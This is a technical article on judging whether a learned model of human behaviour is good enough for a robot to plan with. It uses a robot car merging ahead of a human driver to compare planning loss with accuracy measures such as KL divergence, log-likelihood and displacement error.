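# Judging whether a learned human model is good enough for a robot to plan with

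## Human models and how robots plan with them

In robotics, a human model is any model a robot uses to predict what a person will do or to estimate what the person wants. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) describes both uses. Robots that share roads, kitchens and factory floors with people need such models because the result of a robot's action often depends on how people respond to it. Engineers can't measure what a person wants and correct the robot's model to match, as they can with the friction of a joint, so the robot works with an estimate, and its designer has to judge whether that estimate is good enough to plan with.

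### A car that wants to merge

A robot car is driving in the middle lane of a three-lane road. Trucks block the middle and right lanes ahead. The left lane is open, but a human driver is approaching in it from a little way behind. The car can move over in front of the driver, who would then have to slow down, or it can wait and merge behind. Going first saves time, but it is dangerous if the driver does not make room.

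Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) built this scene in simulation in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human-robot interaction). It derives from *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016), in which a car planned merges that caused a human driver to slow down. Autonomous cars had usually treated other drivers as moving obstacles, forecasting their paths and staying out of the way. In *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, Dragan (2017) points out that such a car may never manage to merge on a highway, or may get stuck at a four-way stop. In a driving-simulator study that Dragan describes, a car that planned with a model of the driver's reactions earned significantly more reward than one that treated the driver as an obstacle.

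Changing the human model can reverse the robot's plan. In simulations from *Decision making in dynamic and interactive environments based on cognitive hierarchy theory* (2019), a car that has to merge goes ahead of a driver it models as cautious but behind one it models as aggressive, whom it predicts will not yield.

### Rewards, policies and planners

A reward function scores states and actions by how much an agent wants them. Roboticists commonly write it as a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of the situation:

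r = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θₙφₙ

The features φ for Swamy and colleagues' simulated driver measure closeness to the other car, closeness to the lane edges, forward progress, harsh acceleration or steering, and leaving the road. The weights θ set how much each feature matters. A learned reward is an estimate of such a function, fitted to a person's behaviour or feedback.

A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. It describes what an agent does, but not why. A behaviour model is the robot's estimate of a person's policy, and designers build it in two main ways. They can train a black-box neural network on recorded responses, or they can assume that the person is pursuing some reward, estimate the reward's weights, and derive the behaviour from them.

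The planner searches the robot's possible action sequences for the one with the highest total reward over some horizon. The car usually carries out only the first action of that sequence, looks at what the driver did, and plans again.

### The Boltzmann model

People do not always take the action that serves them best, so a behaviour model needs room for error. Most reward-based models make room with one formula, which Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning:

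P(a|s) ∝ exp(βQ(s,a))

Here s is the situation, a is an action, and Q(s,a) is the total reward the person can expect from taking that action and then carrying on. Dividing each exponential by the sum of the exponentials for all available actions turns the scores into probabilities. The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the person picks the better action. If braking is worth one unit more to the driver than holding speed, the model gives braking a probability of 50% at β = 0, about 73% at β = 1, and about 95% at β = 3. As β grows without limit, this probability approaches 100%.

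Pitis derives the exponential from two requirements: better actions must be more probable, and the ratio between the probabilities of two actions, ψ(d), must depend only on the difference d in their values. With three or more actions, these ratios are consistent only if ψ(d₁)ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂), and the only increasing functions that satisfy this equation are exponentials. Pitis proposes the requirements as rules for how an artificial agent should choose, and whether people follow them is an empirical question.

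The Boltzmann model can mispredict people's choices when several options are nearly the same. Bobu and colleagues asked people to pick a route around an obstacle on a grid. When there was one good route on the left and its mirror image on the right, 47.5% went left. Another group saw the same left route and three similar routes on the right. Based on the first group's preferences, the Boltzmann model predicted that 23% of the second group would go left, simply because there were more options on the right. But 41% did, and the difference from the prediction was statistically significant even though the group had only 37 people. Similarly, if a designer lists three slightly different ways of braking and only one way of holding speed, the model predicts a higher chance of braking even though the driver has not changed.

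The randomness in the formula can also be interpreted in more than one way. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that in economics, the same probabilities arise for a person who always chooses the best option but knows things the observer cannot see. For example, a driver who fails to brake may have made a mistake, or may have seen a motorcycle close behind.

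### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that a given behaviour would maximise. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward function and finds, by trial and error, a policy that scores well on it. Ng and Russell (2000) reversed this problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, with two uses in mind: learning a skill from an expert and finding out what a natural system is optimising.

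Most of the algorithms start with a guess at the weights, compute how a person with those weights would behave, compare the result with the recordings, adjust the weights and repeat. Recordings of drivers who brake early whenever a car cuts in will raise the weight on distance, while recordings of drivers who close the gap will raise the weight on progress. A Bayesian version instead keeps a belief over many possible weights. After each observed action, it multiplies the belief in each candidate θ by the probability the Boltzmann model gives that action under θ.

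Learning a reward is useful because it may carry over to places where recorded actions do not. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, give the example of a robot that learns to cross a city quickly from an expert's routes. At an intersection the expert never visited, a robot that copies the expert's turns has no turn to copy, but one that has learned to prefer high speed limits and few stop signs can still choose a road. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) notes that copying works well enough where data are plentiful and new situations resemble the old ones, and gives highway driving as one example.

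### Measuring the gap between two predictions

Designers need some way to score a behaviour model against what people do, and many use KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). It measures how badly one probability distribution stands in for another. If P is how the driver behaves and M is what the model predicts, then

KL(P‖M) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / M(x) )

with the sum running over all outcomes x.

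Suppose the driver yields 80% of the time and refuses otherwise. A model that predicts a 50% chance of yielding has a divergence of 0.8·ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2·ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. A model that predicts 80% has a divergence of zero. One that predicts 99% scores about 0.43, worse than the 50% model, because it gives a 1% probability to a refusal that happens 20% of the time. A model that gives refusal zero probability has an infinite divergence. The measure is also not symmetric, since swapping the 80% and the 50% gives about 0.22. The formula doesn't account for what the car does with the prediction or how bad a collision would be.

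### The nested planning problem

Planning around a person puts one optimisation inside another. Write r for the car's plan and h for the driver's. For any plan r, the simplest reward-based model predicts the response that is best for the driver:

h(r) = the h that maximises R_driver(r, h)

The car then picks the plan that comes out best once that response is taken into account:

best plan = the r that maximises R_robot(r, h(r))

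For each candidate, such as a merge in front, the planner looks up the predicted response and scores the two together. If the model gives probabilities instead of a single response, as the Boltzmann model does, the planner averages the car's reward over the possible responses.

The nested version is already a simplification. In a full treatment, the car and the driver would reason about each other as players in a game. According to Dragan, the computation for that is intractable, the game usually has many equilibria with no sign of which one the person has in mind, and people do not make everyday decisions this way. The nested version instead assumes that the driver takes the car's plan as fixed and responds to it. The driver must then know the plan in advance, which Swamy and colleagues concede amounts to reading the robot's mind. *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging*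 (2018) also objects that earlier work with this formulation rewarded the car for slowing the human driver, when a reward that encodes only the car's own goals would be more intuitive.

The planner needs the model to give h(r) for every plan it considers, including plans that no car has tried near this driver. An obstacle model gives the same forecast for all of them. Swamy and colleagues found that two models can make very similar predictions on recorded driving and still lead to opposite plans. They trained a neural network and a reward-based model on the same recordings of a simulated human driving alone. The recordings contained no reactions to other cars, so the network's forecast hardly changed when the planner varied the car's plan, and the car let the human pass. The reward-based model included a term for avoiding collisions, so it predicted that the human would slow down, and the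 car merged in front. The test favoured the reward-based model because the simulated human matched its assumptions exactly.

A planner also searches for the plan that scores highest, and a plan can score high because the model's errors make it look better than it is. Gammelli and colleagues warn that optimisation exploits such errors in learned models generally.

### Predicting a person and serving a person

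The merging car is supposed to act on its passenger's reward. It estimates the other driver's reward to predict what that driver will do, but has no duty to maximise that reward.

Factory robots and assistive devices also need to infer what the person they work with wants. In *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (2014), Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues sorted recordings of human teams into a few types of worker and learned a reward function for each type, including what that worker wants the robot to do. The robot infers which type a new colleague belongs to and plans accordingly. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), a robot that shares control with its user infers the user's goal by applying the Boltzmann model to the user's steering.

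A reward function used for prediction only needs to generate the right behaviour, even if it isn't the person's true reward. Rawat and Rust give an extreme example in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of how often the person takes it. The resulting model reproduces the person's behaviour perfectly, although its reward generally differs from the true one.

That reward would be useless to a robot meant to serve the person it models. A driver who never makes room for merging cars may be in a hurry, or he may never check his mirrors. A merging car can ignore the difference because the forecast is the same. But if the driver buys a robot car, he may want it to drive briskly if he was in a hurry, and would hardly want it to copy him if he was inattentive. According to Rawat and Rust, economists similarly hold that a summary of behaviour supports some forecasts, but that judging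 whether a change leaves people better off requires an estimate of their preferences.

When the robot changes the situation, the choice among rewards that fit the old data can matter for prediction too. A model that correctly predicts how people drove on last year's roads may not predict how they will drive next to a car that drives in a new way, because rewards that fit the old data can predict different responses to that car.

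### Why the reward is only approximately known

Sometimes the form of the reward is right, but there are too few data to determine the weights. A dozen recorded merges are compatible with many trade-offs between distance and progress. Gammelli and colleagues describe the standard response of keeping a range of plausible models and choosing a plan that does well on average across them. More data narrow the range if they cover the relevant situations. If every recorded driver had an empty lane to move into, the robot can learn little from the recordings about the weight on being boxed in. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) has the robot ask the person targeted questions when the teaching data leave some features underspecified in this way.

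More data does not help when the model lacks a feature that the person cares about. One of Swamy and colleagues' simulated drivers dislikes having a car in the blind spot, but the robot's model has no term for blind spots. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) describes a robot arm with the same defect. When a woman pushes the arm to keep it farther away from her, it cannot represent that preference, so it changes its objective in a way she did not intend. Keeping a belief over many hypotheses does not solve the problem, because updating the belief only shifts confidence among them, and all of them may be wrong. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) therefore has the robot use β to check whether any hypothesis explains the person's input. If the person looks close to random under every hypothesis,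 the hypotheses are probably at fault. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) instead learns the reward without a fixed list of features.

Even with every relevant feature and unlimited data, several rewards can fit the same behaviour. In the Boltzmann model, only the product βQ affects the probabilities, so a driver with strong preferences and a low β acts exactly like one with mild preferences and a high β. A reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, including the recorded behaviour. Ng and Russell already treated this ambiguity as the key difficulty. Rawat and Rust add that rewards which agree in one environment can predict different behaviour in another, and that observing the same person in two sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to a constant. A carmaker can rarely observe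 the drivers its cars will meet in this way.

### The designer's question

Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask how accurate a model of human behaviour must be for the reward inferred from it to be accurate. The designer of the merging car faces the same question, but her car will also act on the model. She has recordings of drivers and a model that fits them to some degree, but the planner will put the car into gaps where no recorded car went. She also cannot look up the driver's true reward, so she has to work out what else to measure to know whether the model is good enough.

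## What a wrong human model costs the robot's plan

A robot can predict a person badly and still choose the right plan, so the designer needs to know what an error costs as well as how large it is. Planning loss is the value of the best plan under the person's true behaviour minus the true value of the plan the robot chose with its model. Write J(r, H) for the total reward the merging car can expect from plan r if the driver behaves as H, and M for the car's model of the driver. Then

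r* = the r that maximises J(r, H)

r_M = the r that maximises J(r, M)

planning loss = J(r*, H) − J(r_M, H)

The last line evaluates both plans under the true behaviour. The model affects the loss only through the plan the car chooses, so a model that leads the car to choose r* has zero loss, however odd its other predictions are.

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) defines loss more strictly, as the largest gap between the two ways of acting across all possible starting states. By this definition, a car that plans perfectly everywhere except at one junction can have a large loss even though its average loss is small.

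### The merge with numbers

Suppose that merging ahead pays +10 if the driver yields and −100 if he doesn't, and that waiting pays 0. If the driver yields with probability p, merging is worth

10p − 100(1 − p) = 110p − 100

The average value of merging is positive only if p exceeds 10/11, or about 0.91. If the true value of p is 0.85, merging is worth −6.5 on average, and the best plan is to wait.

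If the model puts the chance at 0.95, merging has an expected value of +4.5, so the car merges and the planning loss is 6.5. If the model puts the chance at 0.30, merging has an expected value of −67, so the car waits and the planning loss is zero. The second model leads to the better decision even though its KL divergence from the truth is larger (0.65 against 0.07).

In this situation, every model that puts the chance of yielding below 10/11 has a loss of zero, and every model that puts it above 10/11 has a loss of 6.5. When the true chance is near the threshold, a small error can easily change the plan, but the loss is small. If the true chance were 0.90 and the model put it at 0.92, the car would wrongly merge and lose only 1. The 0.30 model has zero loss here because this driver's true chance of yielding is also below the threshold. With a driver who yields 95% of the time, the car would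 still wait and lose 4.5 each time.

A short piece of algebra shows which predictions matter when there are many plans. Let e(r) be the size of the model's error about the value of plan r. The model rates r_M at least as high as r*, so r_M can be truly worse only by as much as the model undervalues r* and overvalues r_M together:

planning loss ≤ e(r*) + e(r_M)

In the merge, r* is waiting, which has a value of 0 whatever the driver does, so the model has no error there. The 0.95 model's prediction for merging is +4.5 when the true value is −6.5. That is an overestimate of 11, and the loss of 6.5 is within that limit. The model can be wrong about hundreds of other manoeuvres without causing any loss, as long as none of those errors makes a bad manoeuvre look best. But the designer can't tell in advance which plan will be r_M, because that depends on where the errors are.

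### Why planners choose overestimated plans

Suppose the car has ten equally good plans, and the model's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and variance one. The planner picks the plan with the highest estimate, which is the one with the largest error, and that error averages about 1.5. With thirty plans, it averages about 2. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis, where the option that looks best is worse on average than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased.

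A robot can overestimate the value of its chosen plan without losing anything by choosing it. *Valuing Winners*, a 2026 paper on picking the best treatment from randomised experiments, distinguishes the gap between the winner's estimated and true value from regret, which is zero whenever the winner is the best option. The car with ten equal plans overestimates its choice by 1.5 but has no planning loss.

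Loss appears when the plans differ. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), Smith and Winkler give figures for three options whose true values lie a distance Δ apart, with errors of standard deviation one:

| Distance Δ between true values | Average overestimate of the winner | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

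At Δ = 1, the planner chooses wrongly 27% of the time and loses at least 1 each time, so its average loss is at least 0.27. Wrong choices are common at Δ = 0 but cause no loss, and at Δ = 3 they cause large losses but are very rare. The average loss is therefore largest when the plans differ by about the size of the model's errors.

However, a human model's errors are rarely independent. If the model overestimates how willing the driver is to brake, the car will overrate every plan that involves cutting in front of him. It may then rank the possible merges correctly but still merge when it shouldn't.

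Misspecification can make the problem much worse. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model is accurate and calibrated on randomised historical data, but the option it ranks highest is worthless. The true best option is a treatment level t₀ between 0 and 1, with an outcome of y_max. The optimiser picks a different level, for which the model predicts (1 + t₀)/2 · y_max and the true outcome is zero. With t₀ = 0.9, the model predicts 95% of the best possible outcome, and the planning loss is the full y_max. The loss occurs because optimising selects a treatment level where the model is badly wrong. A merging car could fail the same way if its model has learned, from ordinary gaps, that tighter merges save time. The planner would pick the tightest gap on its list, where no driver can brake soon enough.

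Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) point out in *Mismatched No More* that an agent may seek out the few states where an accurate model is wrong, or may act in ways that never expose the errors of an inaccurate one. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the underlying problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, which is that engineers fit the model to make the data likely but then use it to earn reward. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) survey attempted remedies in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* and report that a model's accuracy is often uncorrelated with the quality of the actions chosen with it.

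*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) compares several trained versions of one world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change, in tests without people. The version with a one-step prediction error of 0.116 reached 13 of 50 distant goals, and a version with an error of 0.829 reached 40. A third, with an error of 0.410, reached only 7, so less accurate versions did not always reach more goals. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), which studies the same mismatch, cautions that how much history each version takes in could also explain the difference.

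### A simulated driver, twice

Nobody can compute planning loss exactly for real drivers, because nobody knows H. Simulated drivers avoid this problem because their H is known. Swamy and colleagues published two versions of their comparison between a reward-based model and a neural network, on different tasks, and the conclusions differ.

In the January 2019 version, by Rohan Choudhury, Gokul Swamy, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Anca Dragan, the robot car starts behind the human in the same lane. Its reward puts ten times as much weight on forward progress as the human's does. The robot car's best plan is to make the human move aside while it barely leaves the lane. The reward-based model did best and needed the least data, again with a simulated human that matched its assumptions. When the car planned with a network trained on recordings of the human near a car on preset paths, it never learned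 to pass. Another network, retrained repeatedly on the car's own drives, did almost as well as the reward-based model but needed about a hundred times more data.

The researchers then changed the simulated human in ways the reward-based model could not represent, and compared it with the retrained network.

| Simulated human | How it departs from the model's assumptions | Better model in the January 2019 task |
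|---|---|---|
| Obstructed view | Does not see cars in its blind spots | Reward-based |
| Lane prediction | Swerves away if the car angles towards its lane | Reward-based |
| Blind-spot protective | Dislikes having a car in its blind spot | Reward-based |
| Bounded controls | Accelerates and turns only half as hard | Reward-based |
| Non-isotropic distance | Keeps a different distance lengthwise than sideways | Network, after 900 samples |
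| Myopic | Plans only one step ahead | Network, after 500 samples |
| Panicking | Drives slowly and stops if a car comes close behind | Network, by a wide margin |

With the panicking human, the car that used the reward-based model barely got around the stopped vehicle, while the car that used the network changed lanes and passed at full speed. The January paper concluded that a reward-based model tolerates modest errors in its assumptions, but a black-box network eventually outperforms it given enough interaction data.

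The group later decided that a car could do too well on this task with a bad human model. Most of the wrong predictions were that the human would leave the robot's lane, and these still led the car to the correct plan, so most bad models had little or no planning loss. For the revised version, the group designed the three-lane merge, in which the car waits behind and gets less reward if its model doesn't predict that the car can influence the human.

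### Data in which the robot has little influence

In the revision, after the initial training on a human driving alone, Swamy and colleagues also added recordings in which the other car held a constant speed near the human. The human reacts mildly in these recordings, but not as they would to a car cutting in. The added data improved the reward-based model but not the network, and the robot car planning with the network kept waiting.

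Retraining the network on the car's own drives did not help either, which surprised the researchers. The car starts out merging behind the human, so the new data include no drives in which it cuts in front, and the retrained network still predicts almost no reaction. Even if the network predicted every drive the car makes correctly, the planning loss would remain, because the error is about a plan the car never tries.

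The network reached the reward-based model's level only after the researchers added training data from a car that already followed the best plan, which they had computed from the simulated human's true behaviour. Even then, it needed about ten times as much data. A carmaker has no access to that plan, but the researchers suggest that recordings of people merging in front of one another might serve instead, if people make the same manoeuvre that would be best for the robot. They also tested a method with no human model, which learned to drive by trial and error. It used several orders of magnitude more data and never matched the others.

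The reward-based model was somewhat lucky that its initial training left a nonzero weight on its collision-avoidance term. The researchers concede that with a different starting point and no recorded influence, it would have got stuck like the network.

### When a wrong prediction gives a better plan

In the revised experiment, the researchers added another simulated human, designed to make the reward-based model dangerous. This aggressive driver tries to stay in front of the robot car. The researchers reversed the sign of the driver's car-avoidance term and centred the term on a spot ahead of the robot, so the driver is drawn to where the robot is trying to go. The reward-based model cannot represent this and overestimates how much the driver will slow down.

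The car that used this wrong model earned more reward than the car that used the network, even though the network had data from the right kind of interaction. This happened because the planner looks only a few steps ahead and accepts a plan that no small change would improve. Merging in front of the aggressive driver is a bad choice over those few steps but earns more reward over the whole drive, at least under the reward function the researchers had specified. The wrong model predicted that the driver would brake, which made the merge look good in the short run too.

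Suppose merging ahead of the aggressive driver scores −2 over the steps the planner considers and +6 over the whole drive, while waiting scores 0 on both. With a perfect model, the planner computes −2 for merging, so it waits and misses the +6. With a model that expects the driver to brake, it might compute +3 for merging, so it would merge and get the +6.

The definition of planning loss at the start of this section assumed a planner that finds the best plan under its model. Real planners often don't. If r_P is the plan that the same planner would choose with the true human behaviour, the loss splits into two parts:

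planning loss = [J(r*, H) − J(r_P, H)] + [J(r_P, H) − J(r_M, H)]

The first bracket is the planner's share and the second is the model's. In the made-up case, the planner's share is 6 and the model's is −6, so the total is zero. Replacing the wrong model with a perfect one while keeping the same planner would make the car worse by 6.

With the other modified humans in the revision, the reward-based model again did better at first, and the network matched it in most cases but did not surpass it. The reward-based model also did better when the researchers trained both models on the original human and tested them with the modified ones. Several of those humans drive more slowly, which makes it easier to merge in front of them, so a car that would merge regardless did well.

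Swamy and colleagues caution that they tested only one task and one reward-based model, with simulated humans whose departures from the model may not resemble those of real drivers. In another setting, wrong assumptions combined with a short horizon could do more harm. They still expect a black-box network to perform better on average if it gets enough data of the right kind. The finding about the aggressive driver also depends on a reward that has no term for how the other driver feels about the merge.

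### Short horizons can also help

A short horizon misled the planner in that experiment, but it can protect a planner from errors in its model. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues studied planners that discount the future by a factor γ, so that a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its value. A γ of 0.99 corresponds to looking about 100 steps ahead, and a γ of 0.9 to about 10. If γ is zero and the rewards are known, the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and errors about the future cannot affect its choice. As γ rises, more policies could be optimal under some model, so there are more ways for an error in the estimated model to make the planner choose a bad one.

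Planning loss has a proven upper limit with two terms. The first is the loss from ignoring distant rewards, which shrinks as the planning horizon approaches the true one. The second is the loss from model error, which grows with the horizon and falls roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of samples. In experiments on 1,000 small random decision problems, the horizon with the lowest loss was often shorter than the true horizon, and it lengthened as the data grew.

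The model in these experiments has the right form, so its errors come only from scarce data. If the human model is misspecified, a designer can't rely on more recordings to make a long planning horizon safe.

### Later tests, with simulated humans and with people

Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, ran a related comparison on highway driving and handing over an object. In their set-up, the robot learns a policy by practising against the human model. They trained eight driving policies, each with a different model of the surrounding drivers, and tested every policy against separately fitted versions of all eight models.

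Policies did not always do best when they had practised with the same kind of driver they were tested on. In tests with drivers that follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard rule for keeping distance, the policy that had practised with that rule scored 26.9. Policies that had practised with five other models all scored higher. Three of those five were learned models that drive badly, with crash rates between 45% and 63% in simulation. The researchers suspect that practising with erratic drivers helps a policy learn to handle difficult situations, up to a point. Two models that accelerate at random crash even more often, and policies trained on them did poorly.

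The most realistic model by a common measure was not always the most useful. The training model with the lowest KL divergence, averaged across several features of the motion, was the best for the highway but the worst for the handover. However, all the test humans were simulated, and each policy's overall score includes its results among the randomly driving cars, so the ranking might change on a real highway.

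Studies with real people also find that better predictions do not always improve the robot's performance. In *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds* (Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa, 2023), a self-balancing robot crossed a small room among three walking people. A neural network's predictions of people's positions were off by 0.26 metres on average, compared with 0.39 metres for a model that assumes everyone keeps a constant velocity. The robot was about equally safe and fast with either model. The planner chose among only ten directions of travel, so a 13-centimetre difference in average error may rarely change which direction is best.

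Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, tested this on a larger scale. Eighty people, two at a time, built towers from blocks at tables around a cramped workspace while a robot drove between the same tables. The robot used the same planner with five predictors, from one that ignored people to a large neural network. Average displacement error, the mean distance between predicted and actual positions, did not reliably predict how well the robot navigated or what people thought of it. People often failed to make room when the robot did, which hurt predictors that assume cooperation. When the robot drove more efficiently, people were often less efficient and less comfortable.

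These studies measured how the robot performed with each predictor. None could measure planning loss, since that would require knowing the best plan given how the people in the room would actually behave.

### Estimating the loss from actual drives

Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, get closer by looking back. After each drive, they compute how much better the robot could have done had it known what the people would do:

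regret = max over r of R(r, h) − R(r_M, h)

Here h is what the people actually did and R is the robot's reward. If the robot wrongly predicts that a parked car will pull out but would have taken the same path anyway, the regret is zero. If the robot predicts that a stopped truck will move off and drives into it, the regret is high.

Hindsight regret differs from planning loss in two ways that matter for the merge. First, it depends on a single outcome. If the car waits and the driver turns out to be one of the 85% who would have yielded, the regret is 10, even though waiting was the right plan. Second, the formula holds h fixed across the robot's alternative plans. A driver who sped past a waiting car might have braked for a merging one, and the recording can't show this.

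Even so, the measure found useful cases. Nakamura and colleagues ran 96 simulated driving scenes and retrained part of a predictor on the 20 with the highest regret among the 76 available for training. On the three difficult held-out scenes, collision cost fell from 10.8 to 3.8, compared with 7.2 after retraining on 20 random scenes. The result is suggestive at best, because there were only three such scenes and average regret on these scenes was the same for both retrained predictors. Scenes with high displacement error overlapped by only 35% with those that had high regret. In one high-error scene, the predictor repeatedly mispredicted a faraway car, which made no difference to the robot.

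### One model, several losses

Changing the task changed the winner in the two versions of Swamy and colleagues' experiment, and the short-sighted planner turned a false prediction into an advantage. The robot's own reward can also reverse the ranking of two models. Keep the true chance of yielding at 0.85 and vary only the payoff when the driver refuses:

| Payoff if the driver refuses | Chance of yielding needed to merge | Loss with the 0.95 model | Loss with the 0.30 model |
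|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0.67 | 0 | 5.5 |
| −100 | 0.91 | 6.5 | 0 |
| −1,000 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |

If a refusal means hard braking (−20), merging is the best plan and the pessimistic model causes the planning loss. At −100, the optimistic model causes it. At −1,000, both models lead the car to wait, so the choice between them doesn't affect the plan. The models and the driver are the same in every row, so neither model has a single planning loss that applies across all the penalties.

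One can object that this makes results hard to reuse. A laboratory that publishes a model of pedestrians wants to report how good it is, and a KL divergence at least means the same thing to everyone who has the same data. Divergence also gives a guarantee that applies across tasks. If the robot's payoffs span a range B, the model misstates the value of a plan by at most B·√(KL/2), where KL is the divergence between people's true and predicted responses to that plan. But the guarantee is very strict. In the original merge, B is 110, and ensuring a loss below 1 would take a divergence below about 0.00017. The 0.30 model's divergence is nearly 4,000 times that, yet the robot loses nothing by planning with it. The designer also needs the divergence for the plan her car will choose. Other drivers react to what the car does, as *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*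 (2023) stresses, so stored recordings may contain no responses to that plan.

The objection is still partly right, because losses in raw reward are hard to compare even within one project. Nakamura and colleagues report a regret of 11.4 for a scene in which the robot hits a stopped truck and 11.7 for one in which it swerves aggressively to avoid traffic. They therefore use the Boltzmann formula to turn the rewards of the robot's own possible plans in each scene into probabilities, and redefine regret as the difference in probability between the best plan and the executed one. On this scale, from zero to one, the truck collision scores 0.56 and the swerve 0.34. This makes scenes comparable for one robot with one planner, but another robot with different weights would get different numbers.

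Other designers can reuse the evidence behind the loss. If a laboratory reports that drivers yielded in 85% of merges, and describes the gap, the speed and the manoeuvre, a designer with different payoffs can put that figure into her own version of 110p − 100 and see which models would have led her car to the wrong decision. For planning results, she also needs to know the planner and its horizon. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* says a planning score is misleading if reported without its horizon, because success in its tests depended heavily on how far away the goal was.

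## Accuracy on recorded human behaviour

The designer of the merging car can't compute her planning loss because she doesn't know how drivers would respond to plans that no car has tried. But she has recordings of people driving, and she can compare her model's predictions with them in minutes without putting anyone at risk. This is a recorded test, meaning that the people in the data can't respond to the robot. According to Jiang and colleagues, researchers mostly evaluate human models by how closely they resemble such data.

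### Log-likelihood

Before fitting the model, the designer sets some recordings aside. She then looks up how much probability the model gives to each action people took in these held-out recordings, and averages:

NLL = −(1/N) · Σ ln M(aₜ|sₜ)

Here aₜ is the action a person took in situation sₜ, and N is the number of recorded actions. NLL stands for negative log-likelihood, and lower is better. For the driver who yields 80% of the time, a model that predicts 80% scores about 0.50 on average, one that predicts 50% scores 0.69, and one that predicts 99% scores 0.93. The last two scores are higher than the first by 0.19 and 0.43, which are those models' KL divergences from the driver's true behaviour. On average, NLL equals the KL divergence plus a constant that depends only on the driver, so both measures rank models in the same order. The designer can compute NLL without knowing the true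 probability.

Like KL divergence, NLL is infinite if the model gives zero probability to something a person did. *S1CogBench* (Hou, 2026) used NLL to score AI models' predictions of people's choices in psychology experiments. One model's software rounded probabilities to four decimal places. In one task, this gave 192 of 108,248 human responses a probability of zero, so the model's NLL for that task was infinite.

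Hou also compares every model with uniform guessing, which scores ln k when there are k possible actions, or 1.386 in a card-sorting task with four options. Of seven openly released models, the one that sorted cards most accurately scored 1.552 at predicting what people did, which is worse than guessing. A model can therefore be good at a task but poor at predicting the people who do it. This is a risk for reward-based human models, because they derive a person's behaviour from what would serve that person well.

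### Displacement error

For people in motion, researchers usually measure how many metres the forecast missed by. If xₜ is the person's position at time t and x̂ₜ is the forecast, then

average displacement error (ADE) = (1/T) · Σ ‖x̂ₜ − xₜ‖

final displacement error (FDE) = ‖x̂_T − x_T‖

where T is the last moment of the forecast. Suppose that a driver who yields ends up 20 metres behind where he would have been had he held his speed, and that he yields 80% of the time. A model that always forecasts yielding has an average FDE of 4 metres. Always forecasting that he holds his speed gives 16 metres, and a forecast halfway between gives 10. The best single forecast under this score is the most common outcome, so a model can get the lowest possible error while never predicting a refusal.

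Many models therefore output several forecasts, and researchers score only the closest one. This is best-of-K displacement error, written minADE or minFDE, and K is often 6. A model that outputs one yielding path and one path at constant speed now has an error of zero in every merge. Its error is zero whether it gives yielding a probability of 0.95 or 0.30, because the probabilities don't affect the score. But the car's decision to merge depended on whether that probability was above 10/11. A model can also get a low best-of-K error by spreading its forecasts widely, since only one has to be close to the real outcome.

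When a scene has several people, a best-of-K score can also combine one driver's closest path from the first forecast with another driver's from the fourth, even if the two paths would collide. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes joint versions of the score, which evaluate the road users together. Even so, Yadav and Meisen (2026) note in *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* that displacement errors don't penalise collisions. A forecast that runs through the next car may have an error of only a metre.

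### Distribution measures

A designer may care more about whether her simulated drivers behave like real ones as a group than about matching each recorded drive. To test this, researchers generate many trajectories from the model, turn each into a list of numbers, and compare the generated set with the real set.

Fréchet distance summarises each set by its mean and spread. For a single feature such as speed, its squared form is

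(μ_real − μ_model)² + (σ_real − σ_model)²

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. If real drivers average 30 metres per second with a standard deviation of 4, and the model's drivers average 30 with a standard deviation of 1, the result is 9. The measure rewards getting the average and the variation right. It can't distinguish a road where half the drivers yield and half refuse from one where everyone half-yields with the same mean and spread.

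Density and coverage both use a ball around each real trajectory that extends to its k-th nearest real neighbour. Density is the average number of balls that a generated trajectory falls into, divided by k. Coverage is the share of balls that contain at least one generated trajectory. A model whose drivers all yield in the same typical way has high density, because their trajectories fall where real ones are crowded, but low coverage. A model that scatters its drivers widely may have low density and high coverage.

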